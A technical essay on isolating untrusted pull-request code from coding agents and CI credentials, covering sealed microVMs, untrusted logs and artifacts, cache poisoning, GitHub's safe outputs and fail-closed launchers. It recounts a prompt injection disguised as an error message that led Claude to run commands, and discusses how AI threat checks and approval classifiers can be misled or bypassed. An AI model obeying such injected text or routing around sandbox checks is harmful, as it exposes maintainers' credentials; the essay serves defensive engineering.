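Much of the dispute over whether to use sealed or limited sandboxes comes from treating the agent and the contributor's code as one job. The agent has to reach its model over the network, but the contributor's code usually needs no connection, and it is more dangerous because an attacker may have written all of it.

Contributor code that shares a sandbox with the agent gets every connection the agent has. Ubl and Arora make this point about programs that an agent writes. A shared sandbox protects the outside world, but the program can still steal the agent's credentials, or use them through a proxy if there is one. Ubl and Arora recommend running the agent and the program in separate virtual machines, and the case for doing so is even stronger when a stranger wrote the code.

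Once the two are apart, most of the needs on Tuttle's list no longer require a connection for the contributor's code.

| Need | What has the need | How to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Clone the repository | Both | A trusted program copies the files in beforehand |
| Install packages | Mainly the contributor's code | A trusted program downloads them first, and they install inside the sealed sandbox |
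| Call a model | The agent | The agent's own sandbox connects through a credential proxy |
| Upload the result | Neither | A trusted program collects it afterwards |
| Query a database | Sometimes the contributor's code | A temporary database runs inside the sealed sandbox, if the test can use one |

Tuttle's advice to remove registry access before untrusted code runs leads to much the same arrangement, so the two positions differ mainly over tests that need a real outside service.

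To make a repair, the agent could edit its copy of the files in a sandbox that can contact only the model, through a proxy that accepts no other key. To run the tests, it would call a tool that copies the files into a new sealed microVM and returns the log. The agent would read the log as untrusted text, change the code and try again. A malicious test could still mislead the agent through the log, but it couldn't use the agent's connection directly.

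Ghosh's example workflow for GitHub extends the separation to the merge. In the first job, an agent works inside the sandbox with access to its model. The second runs the code the agent produced and holds no secrets. The third runs none of the repository's code but holds a token that can change the repository.

Separation has drawbacks. The test machine needs its own compilers and packages, which is the duplication GitHub wanted to avoid. If a repair requires a new package, the agent has to ask the trusted program to fetch it. Ubl and Arora report that compatibility problems keep most developers from using sandboxes on their own computers, but they consider separate machines practical in the cloud. Agents already run commands through a tool, which a developer can direct to another machine without rewriting the agent.

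### Tests that still need a connection

An integration test checks that a program works with another system, such as a payment service or a hosted database. Some of these tests are meant to detect changes in the real service, so a local copy or recorded replies can't replace it. The contributor's code then needs a network connection and usually a credential.

The project can let the sandbox connect to a single address and keep the credential in a proxy outside the sandbox, with a rule that covers every request. This doesn't work for every service. Vercel's firewall, for example, can allow a connection to a hosted Postgres database but can't add credentials to it, so the test has to hold the password itself. The project should then assume that the contributor will obtain the password, and make it useless. It can create a new database with invented data for each run and delete it afterwards.

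Untrusted code can leak data through a test account, even one that holds nothing valuable, if the account can send messages or store files that outsiders can read. The test sandbox should therefore contain nothing confidential, just as if it had an open internet connection. If the project can't create a harmless account for a service, tests that need the service should wait until after the merge.

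Private package registries are easier to deal with, because the trusted program that downloads the packages can hold the registry's credential and the contributor's code never needs it. But a pull request could add one of the organisation's internal packages to the list of packages to download, and a test could then print its source code in a public log. The program should therefore download only private packages that the main branch already lists. The contributor's code can still read those, so if their contents are confidential, the project must also keep the log private.

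## What may come out of the sandbox and how far to trust it

A sealed sandbox protects the project's secrets, but it doesn't make the results true or safe to use. A test run usually produces an exit code, a report and a log, and it may also leave compiled programs, cached packages and edited files. The contributor's code was running while these were produced, so it could have written any of them.

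A project can fully trust only what it observes from outside the sandbox, such as whether the microVM finished before the time limit. Every other output needs its own rule.

### Exit codes and test reports

An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means success. CI systems usually mark a change as passing if the test command returns zero, but the contributor's build and configuration files can change what that command does and which tests it runs. A pull request could delete a failing test, change the answer a test expects, or make the test command do nothing and return zero. A detailed test report is no more reliable, because the contributor's code can write to the report file.

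A passing test result should count only if the project chose the tests and confirmed that each one ran. A failing result is easier to believe, since a contributor who wants a merge has no reason to fake a failure.

GitHub is similarly cautious about its own agents. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a run counts as failed if the agent's final result reports an error, even when the exit code is zero. If the agent produces no output, the system reports the task as incomplete instead of treating it as a task with nothing to do.

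### A submission that makes its own tests pass

Suppose a Python library calculates postage, and its main branch has 40 tests. One checks that a 25-kilogram parcel costs €18, including a €6 surcharge for parcels over 20 kilograms. A contributor opens a pull request and says it makes the calculation faster. The new code leaves out the surcharge, and the expected price in the test is changed to €12. All 40 tests pass and the exit code is zero, but this shows only that the contributor's code passes the tests as the contributor edited them.

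To learn more, the project runs its original tests on the new code:

1. A trusted program outside the sandbox takes the library's source files from the pull request. It takes the tests, their settings, the package list and the script that starts them from a fixed commit on the main branch.
2. The program puts the project's own files in a read-only part of the sandbox, where the submission can't overwrite them.
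3. The script names the settings file explicitly, so that the test software doesn't pick up another one from the contributor's folder.
4. After the run, the trusted program compares the report with the main branch's list of 40 tests, and treats a missing test as a failure.

Now 39 tests pass and one fails, which shows that the change alters a price the project had a test for. The change could still be legitimate, for example if the postal service has dropped the surcharge. A reviewer has to decide which version of the test is right, but the contributor can no longer make that decision unnoticed.

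If the original tests don't cover a bug, they can't show whether a pull request has fixed it. The project can instead run the contributor's new tests on both the old code and the new. A test that passes on both doesn't show that the change fixed anything. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new is better evidence, although the contributor wrote it.

Even the original tests can give a false pass. In Python, a unit test normally loads the library into its own process, so the two share the same memory and permissions. The library's code can alter the test software while it runs, rewrite the report, or end the process early with an exit code of zero. Read-only test files don't prevent this, because the code can change the copy in memory. If all 40 original tests pass, either the new code gave the right answers or it interfered with the tests.

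The project can prevent this interference by putting the checking program in a separate sandbox. The checker sends the library a weight, receives a price and compares it with the expected answer, which never enters the contributor's sandbox. This is easy for command-line programs and web servers, which already exchange data with other programs. A library needs a small wrapper, and the project would have to rewrite any tests that inspect the library's internals.

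Malicious code can still pass its tests. An open-source project's tests are public, so a contributor could write code that returns correct prices for the tested weights and wrong ones for others. If a change is only meant to make the code faster, the checker can send random inputs to the old and new versions and compare the answers. That would quickly reveal the missing surcharge. But if the new code gave a wrong answer for only one input in a million, 1,000 random tries would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

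### Logs

An agent that repairs code reads the log to find out what went wrong, and the contributor's code can print any text there. Prompt injection is easy to disguise in a log because real error messages often suggest a command to run. Tenki, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, describes a demonstration in which the researcher RyotaK disguised instructions as an error message in a GitHub issue. Claude tried to recover from the fake error by running the commands in it. The message would have been even less conspicuous in a test log. An agent that reruns the tests after every edit also gives the contributor's code a new attempt each time, so an injection that rarely works on a single run becomes more likely to work at least once.

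Filtering removes only some of the danger. Before its agents read issues and pull requests, GitHub removes terminal control codes from the text, hides links to unapproved sites, and cuts the text off at 0.5 megabytes or 65,000 lines. A project could filter its logs the same way, but an instruction in plain English would still get through.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, calls content filtering a cat-and-mouse game because attackers can rephrase their text or split it up. It describes a filter that instead decides what an agent may see based on who wrote the text and who has vetted it. A project that applied this filter to test logs would have to count the contributor as the author, even though the project's own machine saved the log.

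An agent that only accepts or rejects changes doesn't need the log. An ordinary program can give it the names of the failed tests, copied from the main branch's list, so no text from the sandbox reaches the model. An agent that repairs code needs the error messages, so it should hold no credentials and have no way to publish or merge anything by itself.

Logs can also expose secrets to human readers. GitHub keeps raw logs out of the failure reports its agent system posts and labels any reason the agent gives for a failure as unverified.

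### Build artifacts

An artifact is a file a CI job saves for later use, such as a compiled program or a report on which lines the tests covered. For safety, projects often run the contributor's code in one job without credentials and publish the results from another job that has them. If the publishing job executes a file that the test job saved, the contributor's code gains access to the credentials. GitHub counts this as a form of pwn request and advises treating artifacts from other workflows as untrusted data, since their contents can come from a fork. The safeguard GitHub added to its checkout component in June does not cover downloaded artifacts.

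A job with credentials should open an artifact only with a program that accepts one format and rejects everything else. It should unpack archives into an empty folder so that no file can overwrite the job's own scripts. If the artifact contains the number of the pull request the job should comment on, a contributor could substitute a different number, so the job should get it from GitHub's own record of the run.

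The project should never release a program that it built while testing a contribution. After the merge, it can build the program again from the reviewed source, on a machine that has run no untrusted code.

### Caches

A cache stores downloaded packages and other reusable files so that later jobs start faster. It becomes dangerous when trusted and untrusted jobs share it. A contributor's code can store an altered package during a job that has no secrets, and a release job can later restore that package and run it with the publishing credentials. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) describes how a tool for finding pwn requests flagged workflows that had a read-only token and no secrets. An attacker could use the cache to get from such a workflow into others, even though the flags had looked like false alarms.

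An attacker used this method in May 2026 against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* explains that a workflow that measured the program's size ran the contributor's code. Workflow permissions did not cover GitHub's cache, so even a read-only job could save files to it. The release workflow used the same setup steps and looked for the cached files under the same name, so it would restore whatever the pull request had left there.

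GitHub closed this route in June. A job that an outsider can trigger now gets read-only access to the main branch's cache, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). This covers pull_request_target, comments on issues, and workflows that start after a fork's pull request has run. Jobs that start on a push or a schedule can still write to the main branch's cache. Ordinary pull_request jobs can write only to a cache outside the main branch's scope. When GitHub refuses a write, the job logs a warning and continues, so the main drawback is that later runs may be slower.

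A maintainer can switch this protection off for a workflow, and it covers only GitHub's own cache. Files left on the disk of a project's own runner can carry an attack from one job to the next in the same way, so GitHub advises against reusing such a machine between runs. The sealed Python test described earlier avoids the problem by attaching the packages read-only and deleting the disk afterwards.

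An agent's notes can also act as a cache. GitHub's agents can save files for later runs, so a run misled by a stranger's text could leave false information for a more trusted run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, assigns each run one of four trust levels: merged, approved, unapproved or none. Runs at each level save their notes on a separate Git branch and can read only notes from their own level or higher.

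Two details of the draft weaken this design. The draft imports older notes of unknown origin at the highest level, when the lowest would be safer. To ease migration, it also lets a run fall back on any cache whose name begins with "memory-", as the names at all four levels do, so a trusted run could apparently load a cache that a less trusted run had saved. The separate branches would then be the only barrier, and the draft acknowledges that a compromised runner could tamper with them.

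### Edited files

When an agent repairs code in a sandbox, the project needs the edited files back, but the contributor's tests may have changed files in the same folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, Pillar Security, July 2026) reports escapes from four coding tools. In almost all of them, a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on a file that the agent had written inside it.

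Therefore, no editor, Git client or coding agent outside the sandbox should open the folder. A simple program can instead compare the files with the original commit as plain bytes, save the differences as a patch, and apply the patch to a clean copy of the project. The program discards everything else on the sandbox's disk.

A patch can still contain a dangerous change, such as a new build command. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a fixed list of protected files, including package lists, GitHub workflows, agents' instructions and settings, and the file that names required reviewers. If an agent's patch changes one of these, the system can refuse it, open an issue for a person to look at, or create a pull request with a review that asks for changes. The documentation gives both refusal and review as the default, so a maintainer should choose one explicitly. The list doesn't mention Makefiles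 or test settings, which can also run commands.

Once a patch leaves the sandbox, it can be hard to tell that a stranger influenced it. An agent that repairs a contribution may put the result on a branch in the project's own repository, where GitHub's restrictions on code from forks no longer apply. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* says that pull requests from its agents do not trigger CI by default. A maintainer who turns CI on for them should treat the code as if the stranger had written it until someone has reviewed it.

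### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub's agent system also checks what an agent writes on GitHub, such as comments, issues and pull requests. The agent can only request them, and other programs determine whether to create them. GitHub calls the permitted results safe outputs.

| Step | What happens | How the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer the writes | The agent can read GitHub, but its requests to change anything go into a file | Fixed rules on the form of each request |
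| Check the operation | The system accepts only the kinds of action that the maintainer has enabled | Fixed rules |
| Limit the number | By default, a run can create one issue, one comment and ten review comments on lines of code | Fixed rules |
| Check the content | The system rejects comments that are too long or have more than 10 mentions or 50 links, and replaces links to unapproved sites | Fixed rules |
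| Remove secrets | The system masks secrets it knows and searches for text that looks like a credential | Fixed rules |
| Look for threats | A separate job, without write permission, looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code | An AI model, by default |
| Make the change | Another job carries out the requests, with only the permissions they need | Fixed rules |

GitHub labels its filters for operations, content and secrets as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. An attacker can't use persuasive wording to get an exception. The threat check, however, relies on a model's judgement, and by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent it is checking, so text that misled the agent might also mislead the check.

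The fixed rules have limits too. According to GitHub's specification, the maximum number of actions applies to each run separately, so an attacker who opens 100 issues could still trigger 100 comments. GitHub also rates its search for unknown secrets as only moderately effective, because a credential in an unfamiliar format can get through.

Fixed rules also can't detect when ordinary text is confidential. Levi's *GitLost* reports a leak in which private text got out through a type of comment the maintainer had allowed, and nothing about the text's form showed that it was private. The reliable protection is to keep private text away from an agent that writes in public.

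If the model finds a definite threat, the system blocks all the agent's requests. If the model only gives a warning, the system in the draft specification refuses actions such as merging a pull request or adding a label, but still posts comments and opens issues with a notice that it has detected a threat. Such a notice is reasonable for a proposed code change, which a reviewer can reject, but it doesn't help when a public comment contains a secret, because anyone can read the secret as soon as the comment appears.

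If a project only needs to publish test results, it doesn't need a model to write them. An ordinary program can fill in a fixed sentence with the commit, the number of original tests that passed and the names of those that failed, then post it with a token that only allows commenting.

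## When no sandbox can be built: refuse, ask a person or run anyway

On some machines, the sandbox won't start. A system about to test a stranger's pull request can then run the code anyway, perhaps after printing a warning, ask a person or an AI model for permission, or refuse. Under their default settings, Claude Code and the build tools Nix and Bazel can all end up running code without a sandbox.

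### Why a sandbox fails to start

Most failures to build a sandbox have ordinary causes. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two packages, bubblewrap and socat, which a new machine may not have. Anthropic also notes that, since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default security policy has stopped bubblewrap from creating namespaces until an administrator adds an exception, and that the sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows.

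A sandbox may also fail to start inside a container, where many CI jobs run. The sandbox has to create its own namespaces, and Docker's default settings block this. Bazel's documentation describes similar restrictions on Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, and on Macs, where a sandboxed program can't start a second sandbox. An administrator can get the sandbox working by running the container in Docker's privileged mode, but that removes much of the container's own protection.

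A server can also run out of memory or disk space for new microVMs. Sometimes the cause is unclear. In early 2026, users of Cursor's command-line agent discussed one such failure in a forum thread, *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*. One user got this message on a Mac, while a colleague with a newer version of macOS did not. An update seemed to fix the problem for one person, but another still got the message after updating, until they restarted the terminal program.

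### The case for running anyway

People who run their own code in a sandbox mostly want protection from accidents. If the sandbox fails on their laptop and the tool refuses to work, they could lose an afternoon to prevent an accident that probably wouldn't have happened. Attacks are rare even among strangers' contributions, so a project that refuses to run code without a sandbox will nearly always be holding up harmless work.

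Nix, which builds software packages, follows this reasoning. Its sandbox is on by default on Linux. According to Nix's manual for version 2.32, a setting called `sandbox-fallback` turns the sandbox off when the kernel doesn't allow it, and this setting is also on by default. The developers wanted to spare people hard errors, especially during a first installation, according to a copy of the original change kept by Lix, an offshoot of Nix. Under that change, the build continued without a sandbox if the kernel denied permission, but any other error at that step stopped it.

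NixOS, a Linux distribution built around Nix, turns the fallback off. Its maintainers also supply the kernel, so they have less reason to expect the sandbox won't work.

Bazel first tries the sandbox that suits the operating system. If that can't run, Bazel uses a weaker one, which is only a folder of links to the build step's declared files. If no sandbox works, it runs the step without one.

These defaults suit the tools' purpose. Nix and Bazel use sandboxes largely to catch build steps that depend on undeclared files, which could make a build differ on another machine. Without the sandbox a build is less reproducible, but that isn't dangerous if the code comes from someone the user trusts. Even Bazel's strongest sandbox lets a build step read any file on the machine, and blocking the network is optional, so a project that tests strangers' code needs another sandbox around Bazel.

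Claude Code's sandbox is a security feature, but it has a similar default. The sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and if it then can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable` to true. The default is false, according to Anthropic's current settings reference. An earlier version of the sandboxing guide mentioned a warning when this happens, but the current one doesn't.

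| Tool | What happens by default if the sandbox can't start | How to make the tool refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Commands run without a sandbox | Set `failIfUnavailable` to true |
| Nix | The build runs without a sandbox if the kernel forbids one | Set `sandbox-fallback` to false |
| Bazel | The build step runs in a weaker sandbox, or in none | Request one sandbox by name, such as `--spawn_strategy=linux-sandbox` |

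People who want Bazel to refuse can be misled by the more general option `--spawn_strategy=sandboxed`, which rules out running with no sandbox but still allows the folder of links.

When Claude Code runs a command outside the sandbox, the command still goes through the usual permission process, even if the user lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt. But in an unattended run with permission checks switched off, almost nothing else would stop a harmful command. Anthropic therefore tells users to switch off those checks only inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox program.

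Running anyway is easiest to defend when the failed sandbox was only a second layer. In the Python example, a container ran inside a microVM that had no network device and no credentials. If the container failed to start, the microVM would still confine the tests. Anthropic makes a comparable exception for sessions on its own servers, which already run in virtual machines. These sessions can start without the inner sandbox even if the user has set `failIfUnavailable`, but the session then doesn't enforce the user's own file and network rules.

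A warning does little to help when a stranger's code runs on a machine with credentials. In the hackerbot-claw campaign, Datadog's CI ran the planted commands within seconds, faster than anyone could read a warning in the logs. A missing sandbox is also hard to notice later because the tests usually give the same results without it, so a project could run unprotected for months even with a warning in every log.

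### Asking a person

A maintainer may have information that the system lacks. They may know that the contributor is a colleague, or that the tests are the same ones they ran on their own machine yesterday. If the sandbox fails only a few times a year, the maintainer also has time to read the change before deciding.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because a perfectly careful user would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmful requests users approved, which would be more useful to know. It does say that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. But these users were supervising their own agents, and a maintainer deciding whether to run a stranger's code might be more careful.

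After Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented, but it also suggests how many more decisions users would face if the sandbox failed. If the same commands all needed approval again, a user who had been getting 16 prompts would get 100, and a mistaken approval could do more harm without the sandbox.

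Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Relying on interruption may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that drifts off course over several minutes, but it works badly against a malicious test script, which can send out an access token before anyone has time to interrupt.

### Asking a classifier

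An AI model can answer the requests instead of a person, which avoids the problem of fatigue. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops about 83% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

The 83% is for overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted, so it is weak evidence about attacks by strangers. Attackers try to make harmful commands look normal, which an overeager agent usually doesn't do. If the classifier also missed 17% of attacks, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 53% chance of getting at least one of four attempts through.

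The 0.4% figure is more directly useful. If it held for a project's own commands, the classifier would block about four harmless commands in every thousand, which most projects could tolerate.

But both people and classifiers often have too little information to decide. The command `make test` looks harmless whatever the contributor has put in the Makefile. Anthropic says that Claude Code makes permission decisions before a command runs, based on the command's text and, in auto mode, the classifier's judgement. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while the program runs, so they hold even if the command does more than its name suggests. To judge `make test` properly without a sandbox, the maintainer or classifier would have to read everything it executes, which has the same limits as any static reading.

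Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Its user documentation is less strict and describes a sandbox as optional extra protection for unattended runs in auto mode. That may be reasonable for a developer's own code, but a project that runs code from strangers should follow the stricter advice.

### Commands that fail inside a working sandbox

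Much the same choice arises when the sandbox starts but blocks something a command needs. By default, Claude Code's agent may then retry the command outside the sandbox. In an interactive session, the permission mode determines who decides whether to allow this.

| Permission mode | Who decides on the second attempt |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of file edits | The user, who gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
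| Auto | The classifier |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody, because Claude Code always refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody, because the command always runs |

If the user has already approved a command with a general rule, the rule also covers the second attempt. A project that pre-approved its test command could therefore run a stranger's tests outside the sandbox without a prompt. The setting `failIfUnavailable` doesn't prevent this, because the sandbox did start. The project also has to set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false and make sure its list of commands excluded from the sandbox doesn't cover the tests.

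The contributor decides what the tests need. A test that tries to contact an outside service will fail in a sealed sandbox, and the failure gives the agent a plausible reason to ask to run the test outside the sandbox.

### GitHub's approvals and holds

By default in public repositories, GitHub doesn't run workflows on a first-time contributor's pull request from a fork until someone with write access approves the run. Once the project has merged one of the contributor's changes, which can be as small as a spelling correction, later ones no longer need approval. Maintainers can require approval for all outside contributors, as Robinson recommended during the hackerbot-claw attacks. But GitHub has not applied these approvals to workflows triggered by pull_request_target, so they would not have protected Trivy.

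TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) describes a second check, which GitHub added in July 2026. GitHub now pauses any run in a public repository that it considers potentially malicious until a collaborator with write access approves it while logged in to GitHub's website. GitHub introduced the holds because attackers had used stolen credentials to add malicious workflow files. An attacker with only a stolen token presumably can't log in to approve the run.

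GitHub hasn't disclosed how it detects suspicious runs or how many false alarms it expects. The holds may stop many attacks, but projects have no figure for how many, and a malicious run that GitHub doesn't flag goes ahead as usual. The holds also don't check whether the runner has a working sandbox.

For runs on hold, TechRepublic recommends checking who started the run, what changed in the workflow files, which permissions the run requests, and whether it downloads or executes unfamiliar code. It advises maintainers to pass unclear cases to someone else rather than approve them just to clear the queue.

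In a project run largely by agents, there may be nobody available to answer a request for approval. GitHub keeps a held run paused until someone approves it, and Tracekit Box blocks a connection that nobody approves in time. Asking a person is safe only if the system refuses when nobody answers, as these two do. Otherwise, the code would still run without approval after a short delay.

An approval also doesn't replace the missing sandbox. If the maintainer misjudges the code, it has the same access as if nobody had asked.

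### Fail-safe defaults

The classic argument for refusing comes from the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Their 1975 paper "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" lists fail-safe defaults as a design principle, which they credit to Edward Glaser. Under this principle, a system should deny access unless someone has given permission.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave two practical reasons. First, people will forget to consider some things in a large system, and it is safer if access to those things is denied by default. Second, a mistake in a system that grants access only by explicit permission tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice.

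Anthropic's products include both designs. Its standalone sandbox program still starts if the default settings file is missing, but it blocks the network and allows writing only to a few folders. If the file exists but is invalid, the program refuses to start. By contrast, the sandbox built into Claude Code lets commands read almost any file on the computer, including credential files, unless the user has listed it as forbidden. If the user forgets to list a file, everything appears to work normally.

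Saltzer and Schroeder's second reason, which they gave for access rules, also applies to sandboxes that fail to start. If a project refuses to run tests without a sandbox, contributors will soon ask where their results are, and someone will install the missing package. But nobody has a reason to complain if the project runs the tests anyway.

### An expected-loss example

The principle doesn't show whether refusing is worth its cost. A simple calculation can compare the costs, and it shows why the answer depends on who causes the sandbox to fail. All the numbers here are invented:

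- A project receives 10,000 pull requests a year, and two of them are malicious.
- The sandbox is unavailable for 1% of pull requests.
- A malicious pull request that runs without a sandbox costs the project €50,000.
- A refusal costs €20 in delay and extra work.

Suppose first that the sandbox fails at random and is unavailable for 100 pull requests a year. One pull request in 5,000 is malicious, so the project can expect 0.02 malicious ones among the 100. Running them all anyway has an expected cost of 0.02 × €50,000, or €1,000, while refusing them costs 100 × €20, or €2,000, so on these numbers the project should run the code.

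Now suppose attackers can make the sandbox fail whenever they submit a pull request. If the project runs the code anyway, both malicious pull requests run without protection, and the loss is €100,000. Refusing costs only €40 more than before.

| How the sandbox fails | Pull requests affected | Malicious ones among them | Cost of running anyway | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 1% of the time | 100 | 0.02 on average | €1,000 | €2,000 |
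| At random 1% of the time, and whenever an attacker wants | 102 | 2 | €100,000 | €2,040 |
| At random 0.1% of the time, and whenever an attacker wants | 12 | 2 | €100,000 | €240 |

The first row is based on the average pull request, but the fallback applies only to pull requests whose sandbox failed. Running them is cheaper if fewer than one in 2,500 is malicious, because €50,000 divided by 2,500 is €20. The malicious share is one in 5,000 among all pull requests, half that limit. Among those with a failed sandbox, it is one in 51 in the second row and one in six in the third.

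The third row shows that a more reliable sandbox makes the fallback more dangerous to use, because when accidental failures are rare, a larger share of failures are deliberate. The fallback matters even if it almost never applies, since an attacker who can trigger it doesn't have to wait for an accidental failure.

With these numbers, refusing becomes the better choice once attackers can make the sandbox fail for just over 2% of their own pull requests.

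That is a realistic worry for some projects. A flood of pull requests from one account, like the one Wiz described, could use up a small project's supply of microVMs. A contributor may also be able to edit the file that sets the tests' operating system or container, and choose one where the sandbox doesn't work. If a project doesn't let contributors make these choices and has plenty of spare capacity, its sandbox failures will be closer to random. But the project has to be confident that it has found every way a contributor could cause one.

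The numbers could be very different for a real project, and the loss is the hardest to estimate. The project may also bear only part of the loss. After the attack on Trivy, much of the damage was to other projects that used its software, which a calculation limited to the project's own losses would leave out.

Refusing also lets an attacker who can disable the sandbox stop the project from testing anything. In the example, a week without tests would delay about 190 pull requests and cost roughly €3,850. That is more than the accidental failures cost in a year, but far less than one successful attack would cost. The maintainers would also know about the stoppage immediately.

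### Stopping the code without stopping the service

People often object to refusing to run code because some systems stop everything when the sandbox fails. In the first version of Anthropic's Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so any startup failure made the product unusable. Users couldn't even ask the agent what had gone wrong.

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside, rather than let code run directly on the user's computer when the virtual machine failed. Now, if the virtual machine doesn't start, Claude can still answer questions and help find the fault, but the code it writes doesn't get unrestricted access to the user's computer.

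Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting can produce either kind of refusal, depending on when the sandbox fails. If a package is missing at startup, Claude Code exits, and the user can't even have it read a file. If the sandbox passes the startup check but fails to initialise, the session continues and Claude Code refuses each command that should have run in the sandbox. An organisation that requires the sandbox on all its machines may prefer that Claude Code exit, because that makes the failure obvious. An AI-operated project will usually be better off if the session continues and Claude Code refuses only those commands.

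When a project refuses to run commands because no sandbox is available, the parts that keep working must not run the contributor's code. Claude Code's hooks and local helper programs run outside the sandbox even when one is available, so refusing sandboxed commands doesn't stop them. The project has to make sure that none of them comes from the pull request.

With that precaution, a failed sandbox stops only part of the work. In a project like Vercel's, the agent that classifies issues could keep working, and a reviewer could still read changes as text. The agent that reproduces bugs would have to wait, along with every build, test and package installation. The failure would delay a harmless contributor's test results but would not cause their change to be rejected.

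A delay does the most harm when the pull request fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using. Even then, the project doesn't have to run a stranger's code without a sandbox. A maintainer can test the fix on another machine where the sandbox works, or read the fix and write their own version.

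## How to build a system that refuses to run code without a sandbox

Attackers may be able to cause a sandbox to fail, so a project that tests strangers' code needs a reliable way to refuse to run it. The project can use a launcher, a small trusted program outside the sandbox that is the only one able to start a contributor's code. For each submission, the launcher builds a new sandbox, tests it, copies the submission in, runs the project's tests, collects the report and destroys the sandbox. If any step ends in an error, a timeout or an answer the launcher doesn't recognise, the result is "not run".

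### The launch procedure

In outline, the launcher works like this:

```
function test_submission(commit):
    job = new_job(commit)
    save(job, NOT_RUN)
    result = NOT_RUN

    try:
        box = build_sandbox(job)
        if limits_hold(box):
            copy_in(box, commit)
            report = run_project_tests(box, minutes = 15)
            result = judge(report)
    on any error or timeout:
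        result = NOT_RUN

    if not destroy_sandbox(job):
        withdraw_this_machine()
        result = NOT_RUN

    save(job, result)
```

The result starts as "not run", and only `judge` can change it. If it started as "passed", an error that skipped the launcher's checks would produce a false pass. The launcher saves "not run" before it does any work, so that result stands if the launcher crashes.

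`build_sandbox` takes its settings from the project's main branch, never from the submission. It needs its own time limit, because a sandbox that hangs while starting produces no error. `destroy_sandbox` uses the job number to find what to remove, since a failed build may leave parts of a sandbox behind. If it can't remove them all, the machine accepts no more jobs until someone has cleaned it, because a process left over from one submission could interfere with the next.

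In the Python example, the submission was already on the microVM's disk when the machine started. A launcher that tests the sandbox first has to add the files later, on a second disk. Some virtual machine monitors can attach a disk to a running machine, and others can at least replace an empty disk attached at startup.

### Four tests and their controls

A sandbox can start normally with one of its limits missing, as when OpenAI left DNS lookups open in one of its sandboxes. Developers can also deploy a tool outside the sandbox by mistake, as CodeRabbit did.

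Before any contributor file enters the sandbox, the launcher runs a probe inside it. The probe is a small program, written by the project, that attempts four things the sandbox should prevent.

| What the probe attempts | What must happen inside the sandbox | What must happen outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to a server the project runs | The connection fails | The connection succeeds |
| Look up a random name under a domain the project owns | The lookup fails, and no request reaches the project's name server | A lookup of another random name succeeds and reaches the server |
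| Read a dummy credential that the launcher has planted on the host | The probe can't find it | The probe reads it |
| Write a file outside the workspace | The system refuses | The write succeeds |

The last column describes the controls. A control is the same attempt made where it should succeed. If the project's server is down, the connection from inside the sandbox fails whether or not the network limit works, and without a control the launcher would count this as a pass. The control would fail too, which shows that the test did not check the limit.

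| Inside the sandbox | Control | What the launcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Succeeds | The limit works |
| Succeeds | Either result | The limit is missing |
| Refused | Fails | The test is broken |
| No answer | Either result | Nothing |

The launcher continues only if all four tests match the first row.

The probe should connect to the server by IP address, because a failed name lookup could hide an open connection. For the lookup test, the launcher has to check the name server's log, since a lookup can leak data even if no reply comes back. The test must use a new name each time so that no server along the way can answer from its cache.

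The dummy credential is a random string that gives access to nothing. The launcher puts one copy in the folder where a real key would be and another in its own environment variables. The write test should use a folder that anyone can normally write to, or the attempt could fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. In the Python example, the submission's folder would work. It is still empty at this point, and the container attaches it as read-only, so the control can write to it from outside the container.

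The controls show that the probe works outside the sandbox, but it could still crash inside, for example because the container image lacks a file it needs. A crashed probe connects to nothing and reads nothing, so the launcher could record a crash as four working limits. The probe should also do something the sandbox allows, such as writing to the temporary folder, and return a random number that the launcher gave it. If the probe returns nothing, the launcher treats the result as unknown.

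The controls run the probe outside the sandbox, and an attacker could try to use the same route to run other code. The control should therefore be a separate program with the probe built in, and it should accept no file names or commands.

These tests can find a wrong setting or a missing limit, but not an unknown flaw in the kernel. They cover only the routes the maintainers thought of. If the maintainers learn of another route, such as Docker's control socket, they can add a test for it.

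### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents can install plugins, which are add-ons that users get from online marketplaces. Because a plugin's owner could change the code after a review, marketplaces pin each plugin by recording the identifier of the reviewed commit. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security firm AIR in September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit, but none verified that they had received it.

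The cause was that Git lets a branch have a name that looks like a commit identifier, and may then deliver the branch instead of the commit. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use this to substitute other code. The agent would install that code without any action by the user and still report the pinned version.

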